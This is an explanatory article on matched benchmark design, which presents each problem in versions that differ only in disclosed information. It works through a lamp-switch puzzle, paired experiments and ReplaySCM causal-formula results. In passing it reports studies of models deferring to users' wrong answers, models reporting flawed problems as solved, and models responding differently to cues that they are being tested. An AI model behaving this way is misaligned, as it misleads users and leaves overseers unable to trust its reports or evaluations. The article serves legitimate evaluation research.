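# Matched benchmark design: measuring what information does to an AI system's score

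## What a matched benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. A matched benchmark measures how much the system's performance depends on a particular piece of information. It contains each problem in two or more versions that differ in how much information they give. For example, one version might include a hint about the form of the answer while another leaves it out. Because the underlying problem is the same, researchers can attribute a difference in scores to the hint rather than to one set of problems being harder.

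### A lamp and four switches

Four switches control a lamp. The lamp is on exactly when switch 1 is on and switch 3 is off; switches 2 and 4 do nothing. Four switches have 16 possible settings. An AI system sees the lamp's state for these eight and must predict it for the other eight, without seeing the rule:

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 | Switch 4 | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off | off |
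| off | on | off | on | off |
| off | off | on | on | off |
| off | on | on | off | off |
| on | off | off | on | on |
| on | on | off | off | on |
| on | off | on | off | off |
| on | on | on | on | off |

The table contains each of the four combinations of switches 1 and 3 twice. A solver who knows that only those two switches matter can therefore read the rule from the table. For example, the table has no row with only switch 1 on, but the lamp is on in both rows with switch 1 on and switch 3 off, so the solver predicts "on".

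Without that knowledge, many rules fit every row of the table. One incorrect rule that fits is "on when switch 1 is on and exactly one of switches 2 and 4 is on", which gives the wrong prediction for four of the eight missing settings. The true rule is shorter, so a solver that prefers short rules may well choose it, but the table doesn't rule out the others.

Suppose a benchmark contains this puzzle twice. Both copies have the same table, eight missing settings and correct predictions, but only one has the sentence "Only switches 1 and 3 affect the lamp" above the table. If a system gets all eight predictions right with the sentence and five without it, the sentence seems to have added three correct predictions on this puzzle, though chance can affect the result of a single run.

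The *generating process* is the procedure that produces such puzzles. Here it could be a short program that randomly picks two of the four switches, then picks a rule for them and eight settings to show, making sure that all four combinations of the chosen switches appear. A *latent problem* is one draw from that program: switches 1 and 3, this rule, these eight rows, and these eight questions. It is "latent" because it includes facts the system may never see, such as the rule. A *version* is one presentation of a latent problem to the system, and its *disclosure* is the set of facts it reveals about the latent problem. The copy with the extra sentence discloses which switches matter, but neither copy discloses the rule.

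Two versions of one latent problem form a *matched pair* if the designer intends them to differ only in whether they reveal a particular fact. The *disclosure effect* is the change in score that revealing the fact causes, with the latent problem and everything else held fixed. The definition of a pair refers to the designer's intent because the versions can also differ in ways the designer didn't intend. For example, adding a sentence to reveal the fact also makes the prompt slightly longer.

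A set can have more than two versions. For example, a version between the bare table and the full hint could add the sentence "Exactly two of the four switches affect the lamp." That is enough to determine the rule, because only one of the six possible pairs, switches 1 and 3, can account for the eight rows. The solver still has to try the pairs to find this out, which the full hint makes unnecessary. A series of versions ordered by how much each one reveals is called a *disclosure ladder*.

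### One problem shown twice, or two problems from one program

Two puzzles can look like a matched pair without being one. Suppose a researcher runs the lamp program twice. The first run produces the puzzle above, and the researcher adds the hint. The second run produces a puzzle in which the lamp is on when switches 2 and 4 are in different positions, and the researcher leaves the hint out. Both puzzles come from the same generating process and have the same format and number of rows. If the researcher drew thousands of puzzles this way, neither group of puzzles would be harder on average.

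But these are two latent problems. A system might find "in different positions" harder to spot than "one on, the other off", with or without a hint. If it scores worse on the second puzzle, the researcher cannot tell whether the missing hint or the harder rule caused the lower score. Enough fresh puzzles would average out such differences, but showing one puzzle twice removes them from the start, because there is only one rule.

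*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) uses both arrangements. Its items resemble the lamp puzzle but are larger. Each has six to ten on-off variables, and logical formulas compute some of the variables from others. The system receives tables of values, including some in which the generating program has forced certain variables to chosen values, and must write formulas that reproduce the tables. One program generates all the problems. The prompt gives an order of the variables in which each formula uses only earlier ones for one pool of 250 problems, and withholds that order for another pool of 250. Only 100 of the underlying sets of formulas appear in both pools.

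For the 100 shared models, the scores with and without the order are for the same problems. The other 150 in each pool have only a program in common with their counterparts, so subtracting one pool's average from the other's mixes two kinds of comparison. Batzoglou also made two more versions of the 100 shared models, one that reveals only a coarse grouping of the variables and one that hides even which variables have no formula. The four versions form a disclosure ladder.

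### What a version can reveal or withhold

In the lamp puzzle and in Batzoglou's benchmark, the disclosed fact is about the problem's structure, meaning which parts matter or in what order they depend on each other. Other researchers have varied quite different kinds of fact.

A matched benchmark can vary how much an AI system is told about what the user wants. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 48 tasks for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to do multi-step work. Each task has a full version and six versions that leave its goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. In the full version of a file-counting task, the agent is asked for a precise line count. When the goal is ambiguous, it is asked for a suitable summary, and when the goal is missing, it is told which file to use but not what to deliver. *AM-Bench* scores all seven versions against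 the same intended task.

The effect depended on which fact the agents lacked. When the goal was unclear, the share of completed tasks fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Part of that last drop reflects how much an agent needs the restriction in writing, since an agent that breaks a restriction nobody stated has not disobeyed anyone. Some test sets of this kind have many more versions of each task. *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, a 2026 paper on instructions for running and deploying software, covers 69 families of tasks with 32 prompt versions each, or 2,208 prompts in all.

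A matched benchmark can also disclose background documents. *Information Asymmetry across Language Varieties* (2026), a case study of Cantonese with Mandarin and Bavarian with German, uses four forms of prompt: a question alone, with a summary labelled as coming from the standard language, with one from the dialect, or with both. The wording of the question and the instructions for answering are the same in all four.

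A version can also reveal something about the user. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with a user's belief even when it is wrong. They gave seven small models multiple-choice exam questions, first plainly and then with an opening such as "I believe the right answer is B", where the named answer was always wrong. With the opinion included, the models picked the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. Adding a claim of expertise made little difference, at most 4.4% for any one model. These models are far behind current ones, so the rates are mostly of historical interest, but the same design can be used on current models.

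In the opinion case, the best disclosure effect is zero, because a system that knows the answer to an exam question should give it whatever the user believes. In the lamp puzzle, by contrast, a capable system should use the hint, and an unchanged score suggests that the system either missed it or did not need it.

To be matched, two versions of the same question must differ in only one respect. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark in which a scripted user pushes back against the model's answer. SycEval varies both the timing and the strength of the pushback. If two versions differ in both, nobody can tell from that comparison alone which change affected the score.

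### Matched pairs and minimal pairs

People compared like with like long before computers. The essay *The Power of Twins* recounts how Robert Bakewell, an eighteenth-century English livestock breeder, divided a patch of meadow into twenty equal pieces so that he could water one and leave the next dry. His visitors could see the result by comparing neighbouring pieces.

Ronald Fisher gave the practice its statistical form in *The Design of Experiments*, using maize plants that Charles Darwin had grown as his example. Fisher described 15 pairs, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant that had germinated at the same time and grew in the same pot. Subtracting one height from the other in each pair removes the effects of conditions the two plants shared, such as soil and light. The crossed plants were about 2.6 inches taller on average, a difference that only just passed the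 usual 5% test of significance.

Fisher concluded that "uniformity is only requisite between the objects whose response is to be contrasted." The two plants in a pot must have the same conditions, but conditions can differ between pots without weakening the comparison. Likewise, a benchmark's puzzles can range from trivial to very hard, as long as the versions of each puzzle differ only in disclosure.

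According to *Fisher's randomization test and Darwin's data*, Darwin's own description makes clear that his experiment did not use true paired comparisons. Fisher's method is sound, but it does not suit the experiment he used to illustrate it. An experimenter has to create the pairs when designing the experiment, because lining up two columns of results afterwards does not create them.

A 1930 nutrition trial in Scotland shows what can go wrong without good matching. *Student and the Lanarkshire milk experiment* (Senn, 2022) describes how the organisers planned to enrol about 20,000 children at 67 schools, give half of them milk for four months, and compare their growth with the others'. Teachers chose the groups by ballot or by alphabet, but then swapped children when a group seemed to have too many well-fed or ill-nourished pupils. As a result, the children who got no milk were already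 ahead before the trial began, by about three months' growth in weight and four months' in height.

The statistician William Gosset, who wrote as "Student", suspected that teachers had unconsciously favoured needier children when giving out the milk. In 1931 he proposed comparing raw and pasteurised milk on identical twins, with a coin toss to decide which twin drank which. He estimated that 50 pairs would be more reliable than the 20,000 children. According to a rough check in *The Power of Twins*, an experimenter would need about 143 pairs of twins, or about 5,564 unrelated children in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a height difference of 0.083 inches. That is more than Gosset's 50 pairs, but still about 97% fewer children than an experiment without twins would need.

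Linguists developed a similar device, the minimal pair, for a different purpose. In the study of speech sounds, a minimal pair is two words that differ in one sound and have different meanings, such as "let" and "lit". This pair is evidence that English speakers treat the two vowels as separate units. Researchers later applied the idea to language models, using pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes if it assigns the higher probability to the acceptable sentence. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) credits Linzen and colleagues with pioneering this kind of test in 2016. The best-known collection, *BLiMP* (2019), has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, which a program generated from templates that linguists wrote.

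*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out that the two sentences in a minimal pair need to be comparable in length and word frequency, and that *BLiMP*'s templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety in structure. Some later collections rely more on people. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), for Romanian, has only about ten pairs per construction, but they were written by hand, and at least 50 native speakers judged every item.

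The two items in a matched pair have the same correct answer and differ only in the information the system has about it. The two sentences in a minimal pair also differ in one thing, but that difference changes the verdict, so one sentence is right and the other is wrong.

Some recent tests of reasoning resemble minimal pairs in this respect. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, wrote 49 pairs of prompts that repeat a piece of evidence word for word but change the question. For example, if two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before one group adopted a new programme, that supports comparing their later sixth-grade results but has no bearing on their ninth-grade results. Kong and Li count a pair as correct only if a method labels both prompts correctly, which catches methods that merely react to how favourable the evidence sounds. The pairs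 cannot measure what a piece of information is worth, because the correct answer changes with the question.

An experiment can include both kinds of comparison. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) pairs each consistent engineering problem with a flawed twin that a model should reject. Switching twins changes the problem. The researchers also ran the flawed twins with and without an instruction to check the problem, which changes only what the model is told. In 25 cases, a model rejected a flawed twin with the instruction but accepted it without; the reverse never happened. The researchers used the consistent twins to check whether the instruction simply made a model reject everything. With the instruction, the models solved the consistent twin and rejected the flawed one in 40 of 45 cases.

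## Why sharing the problem isolates the effect of information

On each latent problem $i$ in a matched benchmark, a system has two possible scores, which statisticians call *potential outcomes*. It would score $Y_i(1)$ if the version revealed the fact and $Y_i(0)$ if it did not. The disclosure effect on that problem is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, and researchers usually want its average over all the problems.

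Language models can answer the same prompt differently across runs, so each $Y_i$ is best understood as an average over many runs. If a system solves a puzzle in nine of ten runs with a hint and seven of ten without it, the hint's effect on that puzzle is 20 percentage points.

The main obstacle to measuring such effects, as Holland (1986) described in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, is that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit. A fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the standard one. Researchers therefore have to estimate the missing outcome, usually from other pupils.

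### When the two sets contain different problems

Suppose a benchmark has one set of problems with the hint (R, for revealed) and a different set without it (H, for hidden). Writing a bar for an average, the gap between the two scores is

$$\bar Y_R(1) - \bar Y_H(0) = [\bar Y_R(1) - \bar Y_R(0)] + [\bar Y_R(0) - \bar Y_H(0)].$$

The right-hand side subtracts and adds back $\bar Y_R(0)$, the score the system would have got on the revealed set without the hint. The first bracket is the disclosure effect on the revealed set. The second is how much easier that set was to begin with, which the researcher cannot calculate because nobody ran the system on that set without the hint. If both versions share every problem, R and H are the same set and the second bracket is zero.

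For example, suppose a system solves 90% of easy problems with the hint and 70% without it, and 40% of hard problems with the hint and 20% without it. The true effect is 20 points for both kinds. The measured gap depends on how many easy problems each set has:

| Easy problems, revealed set | Easy problems, hidden set | Score with hint | Score without hint | Gap | Part of gap due to problem mix |
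|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 75% | 40% | +35 | +15 |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 60% | −10 | −30 |
| 50% | 50% (same problems) | 65% | 45% | +20 | 0 |

In the first row, the score with the hint is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75, and the score without it is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40. The revealed set is easier. Without the hint, it would have scored 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55, which is 15 points higher than the other set. In the second row, the hint seems to lower the score, although it adds 20 points on both kinds of problem.

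Differences this large can arise when somebody chooses which problems get the hint. Imbens and Rubin (2015) give the example of four patients who would live six years on average after surgery and four on a drug. A doctor who knows what suits each patient operates only on the two who would gain from it. Those two live six years on average and the other two, who take the drug, live seven, so surgery appears to shorten life by a year when it would lengthen it by two on average. A benchmark designer who adds hints only to problems that look too hard without them can make the same mistake, as the Lanarkshire teachers did when they gave the milk to needier children.

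### What matching adds to random draws

Researchers can also deal with the second bracket by drawing each set of problems at random from the same generating process. This makes the bracket zero on average, so the gap is an unbiased estimate of the average effect. Holland proves this for any experiment that assigns treatments at random. So a benchmark with thousands of freshly generated problems in each set may not need matching if the researcher only wants the average effect.

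With fewer problems, chance differences between the sets can noticeably change the gap. Suppose each set has 50 problems and the generating process produces easy and hard ones equally often. With the scores in the example above, the difference in mix alone would move the gap by 10 points or more, half the true effect, in about 6% of experiments. A researcher who can tell easy problems from hard ones could put exactly 25 of each in both sets, but this balances only the features that someone has labeled. Two versions of one problem also share the features nobody noticed. Matching therefore usually gives a more precise estimate from the same number of runs, and the gain is larger when a problem's two scores are more closely related.

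Matching also makes it easier to estimate the effect for a particular kind of problem, such as puzzles where the rule is "in different positions". Random draws can do this too, but each set needs enough puzzles of that kind, and chance differences between the sets matter more when the group is small.

Unmatched sets cannot show how many problems a hint helped and how many it hurt. Suppose a system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and its score rises from 45% to 65% with a hint. It may have solved 20% of the problems only with the hint and none only without it. Or it may have solved 35% only with the hint and 15% only without it, in which case the designer should find out what is wrong with the hint. Both cases produce the same two averages, and only matched scores can distinguish them. If a system's answers vary, researchers need to run each version several times, because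 a single changed answer may be due to chance.

### Running the same system twice

Fresh problems have a clear advantage with human test-takers, because nobody can remember the answers. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a 2025 review of software that writes test questions, reports that people improve by about 0.4 standard deviations on average when they retake an identical test, and by about 0.2 when they take a different form of it. If the new form changes only surface features, the gain is often almost as large as for the identical test. A matched pair would be a poor test for one person, because someone who had seen the lamp puzzle with the hint would still know which switches matter when given the plain version.

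Medical researchers have the same difficulty with crossover trials, in which each participant receives both treatments in random order. According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, such a trial can in theory be as precise as an ordinary one while using half as many participants or fewer, because each person serves as their own control. But if a drug is still working when the second period begins, a placebo taken then can look effective.

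A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay the same while it answers questions, and it starts a new conversation with no memory of the previous one. A researcher can therefore run it on both versions of a problem without one run affecting the other. *TACO* (2026) uses this property to train models that call tools. It scores the answer a model would give just before a tool call and the answer it gives after, and takes the difference as the value of the call. Because both answers come from the same point in the same run, the difference does not depend on how well the run was already going.

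Imbens and Rubin count one object at two different times as two units, so even this comparison relies on assumptions. Holland names two, that the response does not depend on when the experimenter measures it and that the first measurement does not change the second. His example is flicking a light switch to see whether it controls the light. This test is convincing unless the light has been going on and off by itself.

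The timing of the two runs could matter for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company might update the model between them. Batzoglou's results for Grok 4 come from runs between 12 February and 26 April 2026. Running both versions of each problem close together reduces this risk. The timing should not matter for a model that a researcher runs from saved weights.

The other assumption fails if anything from the first run reaches the second. *MacBehaviour* (2024), which describes software for behavioural experiments on language models, warns that when several trials share a conversation, earlier inputs can affect later answers. Some chat services also have a memory feature that carries information between conversations. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) avoided both problems by making every call to a model independent and using no memory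 feature.

Tests of agents need a further precaution because agents can change their surroundings. If an agent saves its solution to a file during the first run, the researcher must restore the original files before the second. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) does the equivalent in a physics simulator. The software saves the exact state of the simulated world, then restores it twice, once unchanged and once with a single controlled change.

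### Four conditions

The difference between two versions' scores measures the disclosure effect only if four conditions hold.

**The versions share the latent problem**, including its evidence, such as the lamp puzzle's eight rows. This may not fully hold for one variant of Batzoglou's benchmark. To rule out incorrect formulas, he added tables of values to the 100 shared problems, and some of the additions may differ between the version that gives the order of the variables and the one that hides it. Those two versions have the same formulas and test questions, but any difference in the evidence could account for part of the gap.

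The versions need to be the same only until the system starts work. If a hint lets a model reach the answer in fewer steps, the saved steps are part of the hint's effect. *Bias Cascade* (2026), a paper on simulating social experiments with language models, similarly argues that holding fixed anything that changes after the treatment could block the effect the researcher wants to measure.

The versions use the same scoring, which counts only the eight predictions. If the scorer also gave a point for naming the two switches that matter, a system with the hint could copy them from the prompt and score higher without predicting the lamp any better.

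Attributing a score difference to a fact assumes that the carrier, the text that conveys the fact, has no effect of its own. The lamp hint, for example, mentions two switches by number and makes the prompt longer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit to a prompt combines the intended change with incidental changes in wording, and that models can react to either. Sharing the problem isolates the effect of the whole edit, but the wording still differs within each pair, so researchers need other controls to separate the effect of the fact from the effect of its wording.

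*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows that matching can still leave several explanations for a difference in results. The researchers present the same request with and without cues that it is part of a test, and compare the responses. If the responses differ, they say, the model may be reacting to the change in wording, recognising familiar benchmark material, or responding to the cue itself. To help separate these explanations, they write two paraphrases of each prompt and separately examine the requests that the model is least likely to have seen in training.

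The plain version must withhold the fact that the hint supplies. If the system already knows the fact, or can find it in a file name, it has the same information in both versions and the difference shrinks towards zero. For example, if the fact leaks in a quarter of the problems and a leak helps as much as the hint, a true effect of 20 points will be measured as 15. Working the fact out from the evidence doesn't count as a leak, because that is part of the task in the plain version. The hint will help a solver less if it can discover from the eight rows which switches matter.

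Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, studied facts that a model receives in training rather than in the prompt. Each of his 2,048 programming tasks asks a model to choose one of four values, and nothing in the task indicates which is right. For each model and each of two programming languages, he trained two copies, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that for every task one copy had seen the answer and the other had not. The copies that had not seen the answer were right 24.7% to 25.0% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so there was no sign that the answers had leaked to them.

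### One system, one fact, one set of problems

The effect of disclosing information depends on the system. Batzoglou counted how many of the 100 shared problems each model solved well enough to reproduce every table in the prompt. When the prompt gave the order of the variables, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both solved 58 this way. Without the order, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 28, while GPT-5.4 reached 62. The rise of four is small enough to be chance, but withholding the order clearly affected Claude Opus 4.6 much more than GPT-5.4.

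The effect of a fact also depends on what else the version reveals. "Exactly two of the four switches affect the lamp" is useful to a solver who has only the table, but adds nothing for one who already knows that the two are switches 1 and 3. A researcher therefore needs to report the information both versions disclosed as well as the fact added to one of them.

Even in a perfectly matched set, the average effect depends on which problems the set contains. Suppose a hint adds 10 points on easy problems and 30 on hard ones. The average effect is 16 points if 70% of the problems are easy and 26 points if 20% are. Both figures are correct for their sets. An average can also be a poor guide to a single problem, since no problem in this example has an effect of 16 or 26 points.

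In Singh's experiment, seeing the answers in training raised the scores of Gemma 4 31B by 10.7 points on database queries and 4.3 points on Python programs. It raised the scores of the smaller Mistral 7B by 3.2 points on database queries and 7.2 points on Python programs. Each of these four effects comes from a matched comparison, but the effects are not matched with one another, because the settings differed as well as the models and tasks. Singh ran Gemma's database queries at a temperature of 1.8 and everything else at 0.7. A higher temperature makes a model's choices more random.

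A researcher has to know how the benchmark's problems were chosen before applying an average effect to other problems. If the problems are a random sample from a generating process, the average estimates the effect for everything that process can produce. If the designer picked them by hand, or kept only those that gave an interesting result, the pairs still show what the fact did for those problems, but the average may be quite different for others.

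## Building the versions: a worked example with hidden causal rules

*ReplaySCM*, Batzoglou's benchmark with four versions of 100 problems, is a useful model to follow. One program generates the problems and another scores the answers, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is correct. Some steps from one version to the next change more than one thing, and the results show why that matters.

### Formulas, interventions and replay

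The hidden object in each problem is a *structural causal model*, a set of variables with a formula for each variable that depends on others. In a Boolean model, every variable is either on or off. Suppose a switch controls a lamp, and an alarm sounds whenever the lamp is off. The formulas are "lamp = switch" and "alarm = not lamp". The switch is a *root* because it has no formula.

Watching these three variables is not enough to identify the formulas. The switch and the lamp are always on together, and the alarm sounds only when both are off, so "alarm = not switch" and "alarm = not lamp" fit the observations equally well. An intervention can distinguish them. If someone unscrews the bulb while the switch is on, the alarm sounds, which only "alarm = not lamp" predicts.

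An *intervention world* is a table of observations that all come from one intervention. In *ReplaySCM*, such a table usually has 10 to 12 rows. The generating program may force no variables, hold some at one value throughout the table, or set some row by row. The prompt names the forced variables. The system must write a formula for every variable except the roots.

The scorer checks an answer by *replay*. For each row, it copies the roots from the table, keeps forced variables at their forced values, and computes the rest from the submitted formulas. It then compares the computed values with the table. For example, the scorer might replay the answer "lamp = switch, alarm = not switch" on the row with the unscrewed bulb. It copies the switch as on, keeps the lamp off, and computes a silent alarm. The alarm is sounding in the table, so the answer fails this world.

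Replay does not depend on how a formula is written. In one problem, Grok 4 submitted formulas about two and a half times as long as the originals, and they still reproduced every table. In another, GPT-5.4 replaced a three-input rule with the shorter "X6 or X7". That rule fitted every table in the prompt but failed under a new intervention, so preferring short rules does not always lead to the right one.

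The tables in the prompt are called the training worlds, although the model does no training on them. Eight more tables, the held-out worlds, stay hidden until scoring. A system *fits the tables* if its formulas reproduce every scored value in every training world. It has *strict held-out success* if its formulas also reproduce every scored value in all eight held-out worlds.

### Generating the problems

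The program first chooses how many variables to use, from six to ten, and makes three of them roots. It puts the others in an order and gives each one a random formula over earlier variables, which rules out loops. It rejects a formula if an input never affects the result or if the result never changes. Then it shuffles the names X1, X2 and so on. Without the shuffle, a system could read the order from the numbers, even in the version meant to hide it.

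Next, the program simulates eight intervention worlds for training and eight held-out worlds with interventions that do not appear in the prompt. The roots are on more often in some worlds than in others, so the tables cover a wider range of situations.

Many wrong formulas can still fit a set of eight such tables. The program searches for *shortcuts*, short formulas that fit the training rows but differ from the true ones. It proposes between 170 and 340 candidate worlds and picks those that rule out the most shortcuts. It accepts a problem only if the chosen worlds rule out a minimum share of the shortcuts, set between 75% and 95% depending on the batch. The program then searches for other wrong formulas and adds up to three worlds to rule them out, so the finished problems have 8 to 11 training worlds.

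These searches have fixed limits and do not make the answer unique. Batzoglou ran nine language models and two search programs on the 100 shared problems. At least one of these systems found a wrong model that fitted all the training tables in 76 of the problems with the order and 72 without it.

The program finishes filtering before it makes the versions, so they all share the same tables. It builds each problem in the form that hides the order, then converts it into the other three.

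| Version | What the prompt reveals | What a formula may use | What the system must submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | the roots and the full order | earlier variables only | formulas |
| Block-order | the roots and a coarse order of groups | variables in the same or earlier groups, without loops | formulas |
| Hidden-order | the roots | any variables, without loops | formulas |
| Hidden-roots | neither | any variables, without loops | a list of roots, and formulas for the rest |

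### What hiding the order and the roots did

The next table gives the number of problems, out of 100, in which each model fitted the tables. The last column gives the change, in percentage points, in the average share of held-out worlds that the model reproduced. Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the pattern matters more than the scores.

| Model | Ordered | Block-order | Hidden-order | Hidden-roots | Held-out worlds, Ordered to Hidden-order |
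|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 8 | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 | 42 | 28 | 2 | −25.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 28 | 11 | 4 | −27.3 |
| Grok 4 | 31 | 24 | 15 | 5 | −19.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30 | 15 | 17 | 6 | −19.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 35 | 21 | 2 | −18.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 | 11 | 7 | 3 | −5.6 |

Two other models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek Reasoner, fitted the tables in at most one problem in any version. Their scores were too low for this measure to show how much the order helped them.

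Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by 26 problems when the order was hidden, nearly as much as Claude Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.4 did slightly better by this measure, but its strict held-out success fell from 40 problems to 31. With 100 problems, a drop of nine could still be partly chance, but Batzoglou's count of wrong models also suggests a decline. In the Ordered version, 27 of GPT-5.4's 58 fitting answers contained a formula that behaves differently from the true one, leaving 31 true models. In the Hidden-order version, 36 of 62 did, leaving 26. GPT-5.4 seems to have found the true formulas less often without the order, and to have made up the difference with wrong ones that happened to fit.

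Hiding the order makes this easier because it also enlarges the set of legal answers. The scorer rejects any formula that uses a later variable in the Ordered version, but accepts any set of formulas without a loop in the Hidden-order version. In the alarm example, the answer "alarm = not switch, lamp = not alarm" reproduces every row in which nobody has forced anything. The scorer would reject this answer if the prompt gave the order as switch, lamp, alarm, but would accept it for those rows if the prompt hid the order.

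The set of legal answers grows quickly with the number of variables. Five non-root variables can depend on one another in 1,024 ways if they must follow a given order, and in 29,281 ways if they only have to avoid loops. Moving from Ordered to Hidden-order therefore changes both the information the system has and which wrong answers can pass as legal.

The larger set can also lead a model to an answer that doesn't fit. GPT-5.4 solved one problem completely in the Ordered version. Without the order, it used X1 to compute X2, although X1 comes after X2, and its formulas reproduced only 56% of the training worlds.

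Hiding the roots had a much larger effect on GPT-5.4, whose fits fell from 62 to 8. But this step also changes the required output. The system must first list the roots, and if it gets the list wrong, it writes formulas for the wrong variables. The list also affects which values are checked, because the scorer copies the listed roots from the table and checks only the other variables.

GPT-5.4 named the right roots in 24 problems, including all eight where it fitted the tables. A search program that Batzoglou ran for comparison fitted the tables in 95 problems but had the wrong roots in 13 of them. The loss of 54 problems therefore combines the effects of a missing fact, an extra task and a different set of scored values.

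### The same fact with more evidence

Batzoglou repeated the comparison between Ordered and Hidden-order with three or four extra training worlds per problem. Both versions got the same extra worlds and kept the same held-out worlds. The extra worlds raised the average share of relevant input combinations that appear in the tables from 89% to 98%. The table shows how this changed the gap, which is the number of problems fitted with the order minus the number fitted without it.

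| Model | Gap with original tables | Ordered, extra tables | Hidden-order, extra tables | Gap with extra tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −4 | 63 | 43 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 38 | 27 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Grok 4 | 16 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 13 | 23 | 13 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 14 | 17 | −3 |

With the extra tables, the order helped GPT-5.4 more than it helped Claude Opus 4.6, the reverse of the original result. On the held-out worlds, hiding the order lowered the share GPT-5.4 reproduced by 10 points (95% interval 4.3 to 15.5), confirming that it now needed the order.

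The counts of wrong models help explain the reversal. The extra tables helped GPT-5.4 find the right formulas only when it also knew the order. The number of true models it found rose from 31 to 50 with the order but stayed at 26 without it. The extra tables also ruled out many of the wrong models that had hidden this difference.

After the extra tables were added, the number of true models for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 27 to 30 with the order and from 13 to 20 without it. Its large original gap came partly from wrong models that fitted, 31 with the order and 15 without. The extra tables cut these to 8 and 7. The gap in all fitting models therefore fell from 30 to 11, while the gap in true models fell only from 14 to 10.

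The extra tables also made the prompts longer, so a model's scores before and after adding them differ for more than one reason. Comparing the two versions within each row of extra tables is cleaner, because both had the same evidence.

A disclosure effect therefore depends on how much evidence the system sees, as well as on the other facts it is told. If the table for the four switches had only two rows, a solver who knew that switches 1 and 3 matter still couldn't determine the rule. If it had 15 of the 16 settings, most solvers could see which switches matter without the hint. The hint helps most somewhere in between. If possible, a designer should measure the effect with at least two amounts of evidence, and should always report how much evidence the versions contained.

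### Change one fact per step

The two steps in *ReplaySCM* that change more than what the system knows would be fairly easy to fix. To isolate the effect of knowing the order, a designer could state it in the prompt of one version but let the scorer accept any formulas without a loop in both. To isolate the effect of knowing the roots, the designer could require a list of roots in every version, which systems that already know the roots would copy. The scorer would ignore the list and check the same values in each version.

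A version can change the task as well as the information given, even if it looks like another step on the ladder. In one supplementary set, Batzoglou gave the models a complete set of formulas that fits the tables. The models had to change it into a different set that also fits, and give an intervention that distinguishes the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro fitted the tables in 11 Hidden-order problems but succeeded on 95 of these tasks. The difference of 84 doesn't isolate the effect of disclosing the formulas, because the task also changed from finding formulas to editing them. If the task had stayed the same, the model could have copied the formulas from the prompt.

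It is harder to see how many facts an edit changes when tasks are written in ordinary language. Huang and colleagues made goals, context or constraints ambiguous or missing in 48 agent tasks, with each version aimed mainly at one of the three. They recorded every edit, and their procedure called for comparing the full version with each variant. The comparison covered the request and also the names, descriptions, outputs and error messages of the agent's tools, where a fact deleted from the request might still appear.

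Even so, some of their versions remove two pieces of information. In a sales-report task, the version with missing context omits both which data source to trust and how to submit the report. If an agent fails, either omission could be the cause. A designer who wants to know which one it was needs a separate version for each omission.

A designer must also choose which fact to withhold. *LHAW* (2026) offers one procedure for removing information from long agent tasks. It divides a task description into removable pieces and sorts them into goals, constraints, inputs and context, categories that came from a study of how agents failed on 33 tasks. It then scores each piece for how critical it is to the task and how easily an agent could guess it. Withholding a critical fact that is hard to guess should produce a large effect. Withholding one that any agent would guess can serve as a check on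 the design, because it should produce almost no effect.

### When to cross facts instead of stacking them

A disclosure ladder adds more facts at each step. The alternative is to *cross* the facts, making a version for every combination of them. Crossing matters when the value of one fact depends on whether the system also has another.

Take two hints for the puzzle with four switches. The first is "Only switches 1 and 3 affect the lamp." The second is "The lamp is on exactly when one particular switch is on and another is off." Either is enough to determine the rule from the eight rows. For the second hint, switch 1 is the only switch that is on in every row with the lamp on, and switch 3 is the only one that is off in all of them. Suppose a system's scores on many such puzzles are as follows:

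| | Form of the rule hidden | Form of the rule revealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant switches hidden** | 40% | 70% |
| **Relevant switches revealed** | 70% | 75% |

If a ladder revealed the switches first, they would add 30 points and the form of the rule would add 5. Reversing the order would swap those numbers. Each number correctly measures the effect of disclosing a fact, given what the system already had. But someone who saw only one ladder might conclude that the second fact is nearly worthless. Readers need all four versions to see that each hint can replace the other.

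*TCARD* (2026), a paper on choosing the components of a prompt, notes that adding one technique can strengthen, weaken or cancel the effect of another.

Stacking makes more sense when one fact implies another. "Only switches 1 and 3 affect the lamp" implies that exactly two switches matter, so no version can reveal the first fact and hide the second. Similarly, the full order in *ReplaySCM* implies the coarse order of groups.

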